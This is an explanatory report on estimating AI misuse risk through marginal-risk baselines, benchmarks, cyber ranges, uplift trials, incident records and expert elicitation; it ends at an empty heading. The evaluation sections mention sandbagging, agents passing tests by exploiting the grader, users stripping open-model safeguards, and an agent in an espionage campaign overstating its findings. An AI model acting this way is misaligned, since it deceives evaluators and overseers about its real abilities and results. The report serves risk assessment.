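The marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares the new model with. In the fraud example, yearly damage with the new model is $35.6m. Assume it would be $20m if criminals had only the tools they commonly use now, including some older AI, and $33m if they used the best models already released.

| Reference point | Damage per year without the new model | What the new model adds |
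|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10m | $25.6m |
| Tools in common use | $20m | $15.6m |
| Best models already released | $33m | $2.6m |

All three rows can be correct at once. The first measures how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, while the last estimates how much the risk would change if a single provider released or withheld its model.

The argument for assessing marginal risk became prominent in the debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of these models as the extra risk of misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology such as web search. If a criminal can already find the same instructions online, withholding a model prevents little harm, while society loses benefits such as competition and independent research. The AI Act similarly defines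 systemic risk to include only dangers specific to the most capable models.

Their framework, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, examines existing defences, presents evidence of the marginal risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The steps on defence are easy to forget. In the fraud case, calling the supposed payee back on a known number works just as well whether AI or a person wrote the message.

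Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. This helps explain why researchers disagreed so strongly, since they were often answering different parts of the question. A lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and Kapoor and colleagues call for more research instead of declaring open models safe. They judged the marginal risk to be low in some cases, including automated searches for software flaws. Analysts should not rely on that judgment today, because it dates from February 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

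Marginal risk should also be expressed as an absolute amount. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that if deaths from heart attacks and shark attacks each rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths because they already kill far more people. Similarly, the fraud losses could more than triple and still rise by less than $26m, whereas a 5% increase in a crime that costs $10bn a year would add $500m.

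### Small increments and large totals

Small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose fraud losses start at $10m a year and 10 models are released one after another, each raising losses by 10% from their previous level. The first model adds $1m, and the tenth adds about $2.4m. A rule that allowed any model adding less than $3m would permit all 10, and losses would reach almost $26m a year. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a slippery slope on which increasingly dangerous models come to seem acceptable. It recommends comparing a new model with standard tools such as web search, rather than with every model already available, because some widely distributed models lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

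The problem also arises when companies release models at the same time. Suppose either of two models alone would raise fraud losses from $10m to $34m, and both together would raise them to $35m. If each company expects the other to release, each can truthfully report that its own model adds only $1m. Both then release their models, and losses rise by $25m. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. It also notes that the right baseline is often unclear, since it might include no current AI systems, only competitors' systems, or both competitors' systems and the company's own.

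One reply is to fix the baseline at a particular date and limit the total increase. If society accepted a rise of at most $10m over the original level, the first seven models in the series would pass and the eighth would not. The provider of the eighth could object that its model adds only $1.9m, and that blocking it wouldn't undo the increase from the other seven. That is a fair objection for a single release, but it doesn't justify the total increase. A regulator who can set rules for all eight providers has more options than a provider deciding alone, and can compare the world with these models to one without them.

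The strength of the objection also depends on whether the earlier models can be withdrawn. If their weights are public, the harm they make possible is part of the baseline for later models. A provider can still restrict a closed model, so treating it as a permanent part of the baseline would excuse a new risk by pointing to an existing one that the provider could still reduce.

Defenders of marginal risk have also proposed using it to scale safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes that open models more capable than the best closed ones should undergo the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards. Open models that match the best closed ones would undergo standard evaluation, and those well below them would need only simple checks.

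This puts effort where a release would change most, but it has two weaknesses. As the best closed models improve, an open model moves into a less demanding category even though its dangerous abilities have not changed. Criminals may also get more help from an open model than from an equally capable closed one, because the closed model may refuse a harmful request, while users can remove the open model's safeguards. In the water utility example, removing the safeguards alone multiplied the expected outages by 10.

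A comparison made at release can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that it does not settle how much harm an open model could cause later. Users may adapt the model to new purposes, and defences may improve or weaken. An analyst who records the baseline, its date and the tools it includes can repeat the calculation when conditions change, and can tell whether the risk has grown or only the baseline has changed.

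## Evidence for the estimates: model evaluations, human trials and incidents

An analyst can look up very few of the numbers in the risk equation. For example, nobody has counted how often criminals using a particular AI model break into a company's network. The analyst has to infer that figure from evidence such as test scores, trials with volunteers or records of past attacks, none of which covers every factor in the equation.

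| Evidence | Number it can inform | What stands between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Probability that a single step succeeds | Test tasks are narrower and tidier than real attacks |
| Attack on a test network | Probability of completing several steps in a row | Real networks vary, and their staff fight back |
| Trial with human participants | Change in a person's chance of success | Volunteers are not attackers, and models soon improve |
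| Incident reports | Numbers of actors and attempts, damage per success | Many attacks go unreported, and AI's part in them is often unclear |
| Monitoring after release | Attempts at misuse, share that get past safeguards | A provider sees only the use of its own model |

### What signatories have to collect

Three measures of the Code deal with evidence. Measure 3.1 covers model-independent information, the source of baseline figures such as the number of criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues suggest gathering it through methods such as market analyses and community surveys. Measure 3.2 covers tests of the model, which must include some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of tasks can measure only the abilities its designers thought of. Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after release.

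Appendix 3 requires test results in the full assessment to have internal validity, meaning that they are as accurate as possible for the test setting itself. The simplest obstacle is a small sample. In the water utility example, the model found a flaw in 6 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%, so the expected number of outages could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.08 a year, even if every other number in the chain is exact. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

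Giving a model more attempts at a test does not correct errors in scoring. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compares human annotators with a language model judge. In English-language fraud tests with a malicious user, the humans passed 58% of one model's runs and the automated judge passed 75%.

A model can also pass a test without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a weakness in the program that checks its answers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for such passes in five sets of tasks for AI agents. Confirmed cases became more common with each generation of models until the trend reversed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The rates depend partly on how many loopholes a test contains, so they do not measure a fixed trait of a model. Such passes could make a risk estimate too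 high or too low. An agent that cheats on a hacking test may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, but finding the loophole takes a skill that an attacker might also use.

A result has external validity if it represents how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories can support external validity by documenting how the test environment differs from real conditions and by varying that environment. Other researchers should also be able to reproduce the result.

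### Drawing out a model's full ability

Evaluators can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time. Elicitation means removing these limits. Signatories must match the skills of the relevant misuse actors and the tools likely to be used. They must also minimise the risk of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

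The computing budget alone can change the result of an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated industrial network called Cooling Tower, where a complete attack takes seven steps. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that the leading model in June, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 0.1 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and 1.4 steps with 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported almost no ability. The lower figure might be the relevant one for a scenario about a hobbyist with little money, but even 100 million tokens could be too few for a scenario about a state's hackers.

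Evaluators also need to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In the water utility example, one group in 10 gets past the safeguards, and 6 in 10 of those find a flaw. If evaluators tested only the protected version and were as good at evading its safeguards as the attackers, they would see success in 6% of cases and could not tell whether the model was weak or well protected. The difference matters because the model's ability remains even if its safeguards fail or thieves steal its weights. The appendix therefore calls for separate tests of the safeguards, including under deliberate attack.

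Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days an appropriate time for this work for most risks and methods. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they find nobody suitable after an early, well-publicised search. If they find nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

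A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks as key risk indicators, measurable quantities that give indirect evidence for a number in a risk model. They look for benchmarks that researchers trust, that test relevant skills and that current models have not mastered. They exclude benchmarks scored by another AI system, because changing that system would make old and new scores impossible to compare.

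For their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. They then connected the scores to the risk model in four steps:

1. Rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they used the time the fastest human team took to solve each one.
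2. Select about five tasks that cover the range.
3. Ask experts, for each task, how probable a step of the attack would be if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI could solve.
4. Find where a real model falls on the scale and read off the probability.

A model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of 10 and usually fails at anything harder. The experts have to consider what else such a model could do, since no attacker will face the exact task in the benchmark. The table uses invented numbers to show possible answers for getting into a company's network.

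| Hardest task the AI can solve, by fastest human time | Probability of getting into the network |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 |
| 10 minutes | 0.22 |
| 1 hour | 0.25 |
| 4 hours | 0.35 |
| 10 hours | 0.50 |
| 24 hours | 0.60 |

Suppose a new model can solve tasks that take up to 7 hours. That is halfway between 4 and 10, so linear interpolation gives 0.35 + 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.425. If the analyst instead assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount between those two points, the result is about 0.44. The choice of curve makes little difference here because the experts' answers are close together.

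The ranking is a weaker part of the method. A task may take people a long time because it is tedious, yet be easy for an AI system. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues combined four rankings by a language model and had an expert check part of the result. The mapping also assumes that a model that can solve a hard task can solve every easier one, but real models fail at some easy tasks and succeed at some hard ones. A score of 55% could come from solving the easiest 55% of tasks or a mix of easy and hard ones, and the two patterns might help an attacker in different ways.

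Some steps have no suitable benchmark. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, a limitation Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Yet their largest relative increase was for hobbyist fraud, which depends heavily on deceiving people. For that scenario, the simulated experts had to infer how well an AI system would write a convincing message from hacking tasks, which are much weaker evidence than a test of persuasion would be.

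### When a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. In the invented table, an AI system that can only just solve the 24-hour task and a far more capable one both get a probability of 0.60. The analyst can extend the curve beyond the 24-hour task, but no expert has estimated those values. If greater capability never makes the step harder, 0.60 is a lower limit for the stronger system.

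AI systems quickly saturated Cybench. In October 2025, the best score in Murray and colleagues' study was 55%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 100%, according to AI World, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at the first attempt, though Anthropic tests only 35 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic has declared the benchmark saturated and no longer useful for tracking progress. The "saturation" level in the cyber models was hypothetical when Murray and colleagues calculated it, but existing systems have now reached it on Cybench.

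The evidence for BountyBench is older. In *BountyBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the best agents found 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 67.5% and repaired 90%, with up to three attempts at each task. These results are for models from the first half of 2025, and the leaderboard data that *Scalable Delphi* (2026) collected in December 2025 still covered agents from that period, including ones built on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An analyst should not use 12.5% as the current level, or assume that BountyBench has saturated just because Cybench has.

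Results also vary widely with the choice of task, from 12.5% to 67.5%. Murray and colleagues used the lower figure, for finding flaws, to represent the best AI of late 2025. That figure suits an attacker who has to find a new flaw, but the higher one is more relevant to the many criminals who exploit flaws that others have already published.

Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes it possible to compare models again, but experts then have to answer the mapping questions for the new tasks. The harder benchmark may soon saturate too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on another cyber benchmark, ExploitBench.

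Saturation can also hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* examines why GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had seemed equally good at hacking. Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were close to saturated, which left little room for a gap to show. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, whereas the April version was much better at developing exploits. A score is of little use in a risk model unless the analyst knows which version of the model was tested.

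### Attackers' behaviour and realistic networks

Even a benchmark that is unsaturated and perfectly scored may be a poor measure of risk. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that analysts also need to study whether attackers will adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it. They applied this approach to language models used as cybersecurity assistants. The models complied with most requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk of this use to be moderate because both the advantage to attackers and the potential damage were limited.

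The finding about accuracy concerns models from early 2025 and is probably out of date, but the argument holds up better. A rise in a benchmark score from 50% to 100% could leave the risk almost unchanged if criminals already have a cheaper method, or increase it sharply if the missing skill was all that held them back. The risk equation partly answers this objection because it has separate factors for the number of attackers and the damage they do, but linking the score to those factors still depends on expert judgement. Swanda later worked on the nine cyber models.

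Evaluators can make their tests more like attacks by using a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing. In a range, an AI agent has to explore, choose its own route and use what it finds at one stage to complete the next. The results can therefore help estimate the probability that an agent completes a sequence of steps, which tests of separate tasks cannot do. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw AISI's ranges as a step in the right direction.

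Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task but completed an average of only 1.4 of the seven steps in the Cooling Tower cyber range. An analyst who relied on Cybench alone could have greatly overestimated the model's ability to sabotage an industrial plant, which is a good reason to test models on a range as well. However, Doroshenko's figures are from June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they are not a reliable guide to what the best models can do now.

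An average of 1.4 steps out of seven also doesn't mean a 20% chance of success. If every run stops after one or two steps, none completes the attack, so the success rate in the test is zero. The analyst needs to know how many runs reached each step. If 8 of 10 runs complete the first step and 4 of those 8 complete the second, the estimated success rates for the two steps are 0.8 and 0.5, although both are rough with so few runs.

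A cyber range in which no staff respond to alarms will tend to overstate an attack's chance of success against a well-guarded company. Even a very realistic range cannot measure how many groups would attempt the attack or how much a stoppage would cost.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A human uplift study directly estimates what AI adds by comparing participants who use it with participants who do not. Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies and red-teaming as the most comprehensive evidence. They use benchmarks instead because uplift studies are expensive and apply to particular models, which soon become outdated.

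*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. The primary endpoint was completing the main workflow, which 5.2% of participants did with AI and 6.6% did without it. These percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so one person's result would have changed either rate by more than a percentage point.

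The trial found no significant benefit on this measure, but it was too small to rule one out. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, and an increase of 7 points would more than double the success rate. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

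Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks. Pooling uses more of the data because it counts partial progress, such as completing three tasks but not the whole workflow. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered or raised the success rate. Because they chose this analysis after the trial, the result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as confirmation of an effect.

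The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models it tested. If they had raised the success rate to 30%, about 23 people in the AI group should have completed the workflow, but only four did. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, or a larger one for people with more training, who may be better at spotting wrong answers. It also does not cover models released since mid-2025. No laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model appears to have been published, so an analyst who needs a current figure must extrapolate from an older trial or rely on indirect tests.

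### From a trial result to the probability of an epidemic

A change in volunteers' success rate is still several steps away from harm. Righetti and Halstead estimate how hypothetical trial results would translate into epidemic risk. In one example, they assume that AI increases the share of undergraduates who can produce a pathogen of a given complexity by 10 percentage points.

The calculation below follows the same line of reasoning with invented numbers:

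1. Estimate how often somebody with this level of training attempts such an attack: once every five years, or 0.2 a year.
2. Estimate the share who could produce the pathogen without AI: 2%.
3. Add the trial result: with AI, the share is 12%.
4. Estimate the probability that an attacker who produces the pathogen goes on to cause an epidemic: 5%.

The expected number of epidemics a year is 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0002 without AI and 0.2 × 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.0012 with it. AI therefore adds 0.001 epidemics a year, or one every 1,000 years on average. Multiplying this rate by the average number of deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected number of additional deaths a year.

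As with other marginal risks, the absolute change matters more than the ratio. If half of the undergraduates could already produce the pathogen, a rise to 60% would be an increase of only a fifth, but it would add the same 0.001 a year to the risk as the sixfold increase from 2% to 12%.

In this model, a rise of 7 points, the upper end of the interval for Hong and colleagues' primary endpoint, would add 0.0007 a year to the risk. The trial's best estimate, a fall of 1.4 points, would slightly reduce it. An analyst who entered only the best estimate would conclude from nine successful participants that AI lowers the risk. Using the whole interval in the calculation avoids this mistake.

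The calculation also assumes that attackers gain as much from AI as undergraduates in a trial. Attackers might have less equipment and have to hide their work, but they might also have more time and stronger motivation. AI could also encourage more people to try. If attempts rose from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, the risk with AI would be 0.0018 a year and the increase due to AI would be 0.0016, about 60% larger than with 0.2 attempts. A trial cannot measure this effect, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

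### What incidents can add

Real attacks provide evidence about attackers' motives and choices that laboratory tests cannot reproduce. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output overstated its findings and sometimes listed passwords that did not work.

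The clearest lesson for a risk model is that at least one well-resourced group thought current AI useful enough to build a campaign around it. This counts against the cyber study's estimate that AI would reduce the expected losses from espionage by the most capable states. The false claims partly support the reasoning of the simulated experts, who had expected AI to mislead skilled attackers.

The estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work is harder to use. If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to 10 times as many campaigns, but only if staff time was the main constraint and checking the AI's output took no extra effort. There was also no comparison group, so the figure can't show whether each intrusion was more likely to succeed than one by human hackers.

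Incident databases such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker collect many cases, but the entries often lack the details a risk model needs. Jackson and colleagues note that historical records may show that an incident happened without specifying which AI tools or abilities were involved. Public lists of software vulnerabilities generally don't record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it.

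Under-reporting makes it difficult to turn these records into rates. Suppose companies suffer 100 payment frauds a year and report 20. If they start to report 30, the recorded number rises by half although the number of frauds has not changed, and an analyst might blame a new AI model for the increase. Records of AI use are also biased because providers often choose which cases to publish. Workshop participants were concerned that developers highlight positive examples and leave out failures.

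Attribution is difficult because victims see the intrusion but not the conversation that helped to produce it, and providers that have the conversation may not know what happened afterwards. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents because it had their records. When attackers run an open model on their own computers, no provider has records to search.

Monitoring under Measure 3.5 can fill some of these gaps. The suggested methods include reporting channels for users, rewards for finding flaws, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and searches of public forums and known malicious software. If a provider finds 1,000 attempts to get help with an attack in its logs, and the safeguards stopped 950, its first estimate of the share that gets through is 5%. The true share may be higher, because requests that get past the safeguards may also escape the monitoring. Signatories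 must therefore also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. If the researchers follow the provider's disclosure rules, the provider can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

As criminals adopt AI, incident records also become less useful for estimating the baseline. In the payment fraud example, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.05 without AI and 0.09 with it. If groups using AI already make three-quarters of the attempts, the overall success rate is 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.08. An analyst who mistakes this for the rate without AI will calculate an uplift of 0.09 / 0.08, or about 1.1, when the correct figure is 1.8.

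Older statistics avoid this error but describe older defences and crimes. Jackson and colleagues expect that measuring uplift may eventually require recruiting participants and comparing their performance with and without AI. Such trials will need carefully designed control groups, because web searches now often return answers written by AI.

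## Expert judgement where data are missing

Even the baseline for the ransomware scenario depended on a choice between three estimates of how often a group attacks. There are no records of the same attack with a future AI system. A trial could supply some of the numbers, but it can test only existing systems, and nobody can recruit a state's best hackers to compare their espionage with and without AI. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert elicitation when it assesses the risks of power plants.

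Eliciting expert estimates is slow. The ransomware scenario has 10 factors, and Murray and colleagues wanted an estimate of each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to fill in 50 sets of numbers and then revise them. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Experts who take part may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that events they consider 20% likely happen noticeably more or less often than one time in five. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the obstacles to AI risk modelling.

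### The IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see how the others answered and then revise their own answers, traditionally until the group more or less agrees. Murray and colleagues use a modified version called IDEA, after its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and the evidence alone, then records a first estimate and the reasons for it.
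2. Discuss: the organisers collect the answers, and the group talks through the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Participants make their first estimates privately, so a confident speaker cannot set everybody's starting point. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and participants don't have to agree at the end. In the cyber study, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) led the discussion.

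For each quantity, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two extremes. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, since an expert who has just described how high or low a number could be is less likely to treat the best guess as certain.

The range describes the expert's uncertainty about an average. An expert who puts the average loss per fraud between $0.8m and $1.5m isn't ruling out a single fraud that costs $20m. Experts can easily confuse uncertainty about the average with the spread of individual losses, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, enormous losses.

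### From three answers to one distribution

Suppose the analyst studying the payment fraud asks three experts how many criminal groups will attempt it each year once they have the AI system. Without the system, 100 groups attempt it each year.

| Expert | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Adjusted range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 102 | 110 | 126 | 80% | 100–130 | 112 |
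| Second | 104 | 120 | 168 | 80% | 100–180 | 127 |
| Third | 140 | 200 | 500 | 60% | 100–700 | 267 |

The ranges are not yet comparable because the experts are not equally confident in them. As a rough correction, the analyst divides the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the stated confidence. For the first expert, 8 / 0.8 = 10 and 16 / 0.8 = 20, so the range becomes 100 to 130. Murray and colleagues fit the ranges numerically instead, but both methods produce a wider range when confidence is lower.

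The analyst then turns each answer into a PERT distribution, a curve that peaks at the best guess *m* and ends at the lowest and highest possible values, *a* and *b*. Its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

For the third expert this gives (100 + 800 + 700) / 6, or about 267. The mean is well above the best guess because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. (For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use an ordinary beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.)

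To pool the three curves, a computer repeatedly picks an expert at random and draws a value from that expert's curve. The draws have a mean of 168, the average of the three experts' means, but half of them fall below about 124. One draw in 20 exceeds roughly 380, and all of those come from the third expert's curve.

The damage estimate depends on how the experts' answers are summarised. The median of their best guesses is 120 groups, which gives the $35.6m of yearly damage in the earlier fraud calculation. The pooled mean is 168 groups, which gives about $50m. The pooled mean is the right choice if the analyst wants the expected damage and has no reason to trust one expert more than another. The median protects against an expert who misread the question, but it would still be 120 if the third expert had said 2,000, and that expert may be the one who has understood the danger. Averaging the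 best guesses gives 143, but Murray and colleagues reject this method as statistically unsound because a best guess contains no information about the rest of an expert's range.

They also draw the values for all the factors from the same expert each time. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a success rate of 0.10, and another expects 200 attacks with a rate of 0.05. Both predict 10 successes, but averaging each factor across the experts before multiplying would give 150 × 0.075 = 11.25.

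### A two-hour trial with Cybench

The first test of the approach was much smaller than the later cyber study. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined the creation and deployment of malicious software, one step of an attack on a large American company. Professional forecasters had put a criminal group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how that chance would change if the group had a model that could solve a given Cybench task but nothing harder. The five tasks they considered had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours.

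The two-hour workshop took place online. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. Of the 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two of those seven because they had misunderstood what they were estimating.

The remaining answers implied that the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Models have now reached that level, so the higher range would apply today if the experts were right about what Cybench measures.

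The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions on this from the same material. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model capable of hard technical tasks would help them a great deal. The other thought competition puzzles are too tidy to be much of a guide to real malicious software, where many problems are connected. For a task that takes the fastest team about four hours, the final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in the first group and 33% and 33% in the second.

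No single number represents these five answers well. Their average is 48%, which is far from what any of the experts thought. Their median is 55%, but only because the first group had one more member. If the group sizes had been reversed, it would have been 33%. A pooled distribution at least shows both peaks. The split also suggests that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle the matter, and Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real attacks.

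It is hard to tell whether the discussions improved the estimates or just made people conform. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after discussion, which looks like they corrected a misunderstanding. Another expert raised their estimate for the four-hour task from 40% to 55%, closer to the rest of the group, and might have lowered it if they had been in the other group. The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates, since some participants felt pressure to raise theirs each time the task became harder.

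### Nine experts and one ransomware scenario

The nine experts in the later study had far more time. They worked on their own schedule before and after an online workshop. They considered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, and estimated every factor in it that needed an estimate.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the explanation may be arithmetic, since a probability of 0.5 can at most double, whereas one expert could expect 12 groups and another 120. But the experts may also have been unsure how a much more capable AI system would affect crime, and the tails of their combined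 risk estimate became heavier as capability increased.

This affects how best to use the experts' time, because a tenfold disagreement about the number of groups leads to a tenfold disagreement about the total damage, however carefully the experts have estimated each step of the attack.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Experts usually should, because disagreement with the others is a reason for doubt. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. For the expert at 0.08, the width of the range was almost unrelated to how unusual the estimate was. These correlations don't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

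Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for the same factor, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimates for every level of AI capability. There may be good reasons for such answers, so experts are asked under the protocol to give written explanations as well as numbers.

### Three falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues also used expert judgement in the baseline. As a test, they falsified three probabilities and warned a reviewer that some values might be false, but not which ones. The reviewer disputed all three of the falsified probabilities.

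| Step of the attack | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested 60% |
| Gaining greater control of a system | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a serious obstacle |

Each of his objections was in the right direction. Two of the three false values raised the attack's overall probability of success and one lowered it, so with all three left in, the probability would have been about 61% of the original figure. A reviewer who looked only at the total could have missed the errors.

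Still, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29% (95% interval, treating the three as independent). The reviewer was also on the alert, and the changes were large, between 20 and 65 percentage points. The published record covers only the false values, so it doesn't show how often he would have objected to genuine ones, and someone who called every number a little high would have caught two of the three.

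His suggestion of 60% for the first step also deserves scrutiny. It is closer to the original 50% than to the false 85%, but the false figure may still have pulled it upwards. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this danger, known as anchoring, and suggest that several experts could build separate models before comparing them, which would be a stronger but much more expensive check.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

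The largest elicitation exercise on AI and biological risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

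The participants estimated the probability that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
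| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%.

The first row gives the experts' overall forecast, not their forecast for a world without AI. It already allows for some chance that AI will become this capable, so the fivefold rise to 1.5% does not measure how much AI adds to the risk. The conditional figures don't isolate the effect of AI either, because a world in which AI matches virologists by 2026 may also have better vaccines or more laboratories, and the experts had to consider all these changes together.

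Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional estimate literally, they should then have raised their forecast for 2028 towards 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3's result, and the median forecast for a similar event was again 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect, because the participants were different and the later definition also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. But it gives a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts, since people may find a capability more alarming when they imagine it than after it has arrived and no epidemic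 has followed.

Estimates in the later group also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the group put the probability at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before its results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the participants with AI would complete the main tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists had the highest median, at 40%, and superforecasters the lowest, at 16%. These groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. The virologists' error does show that knowing the subject is not enough to forecast accurately. Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult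 test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory, so an analyst can't correct such forecasts by shifting them all in the same direction.

### Language models as simulated experts

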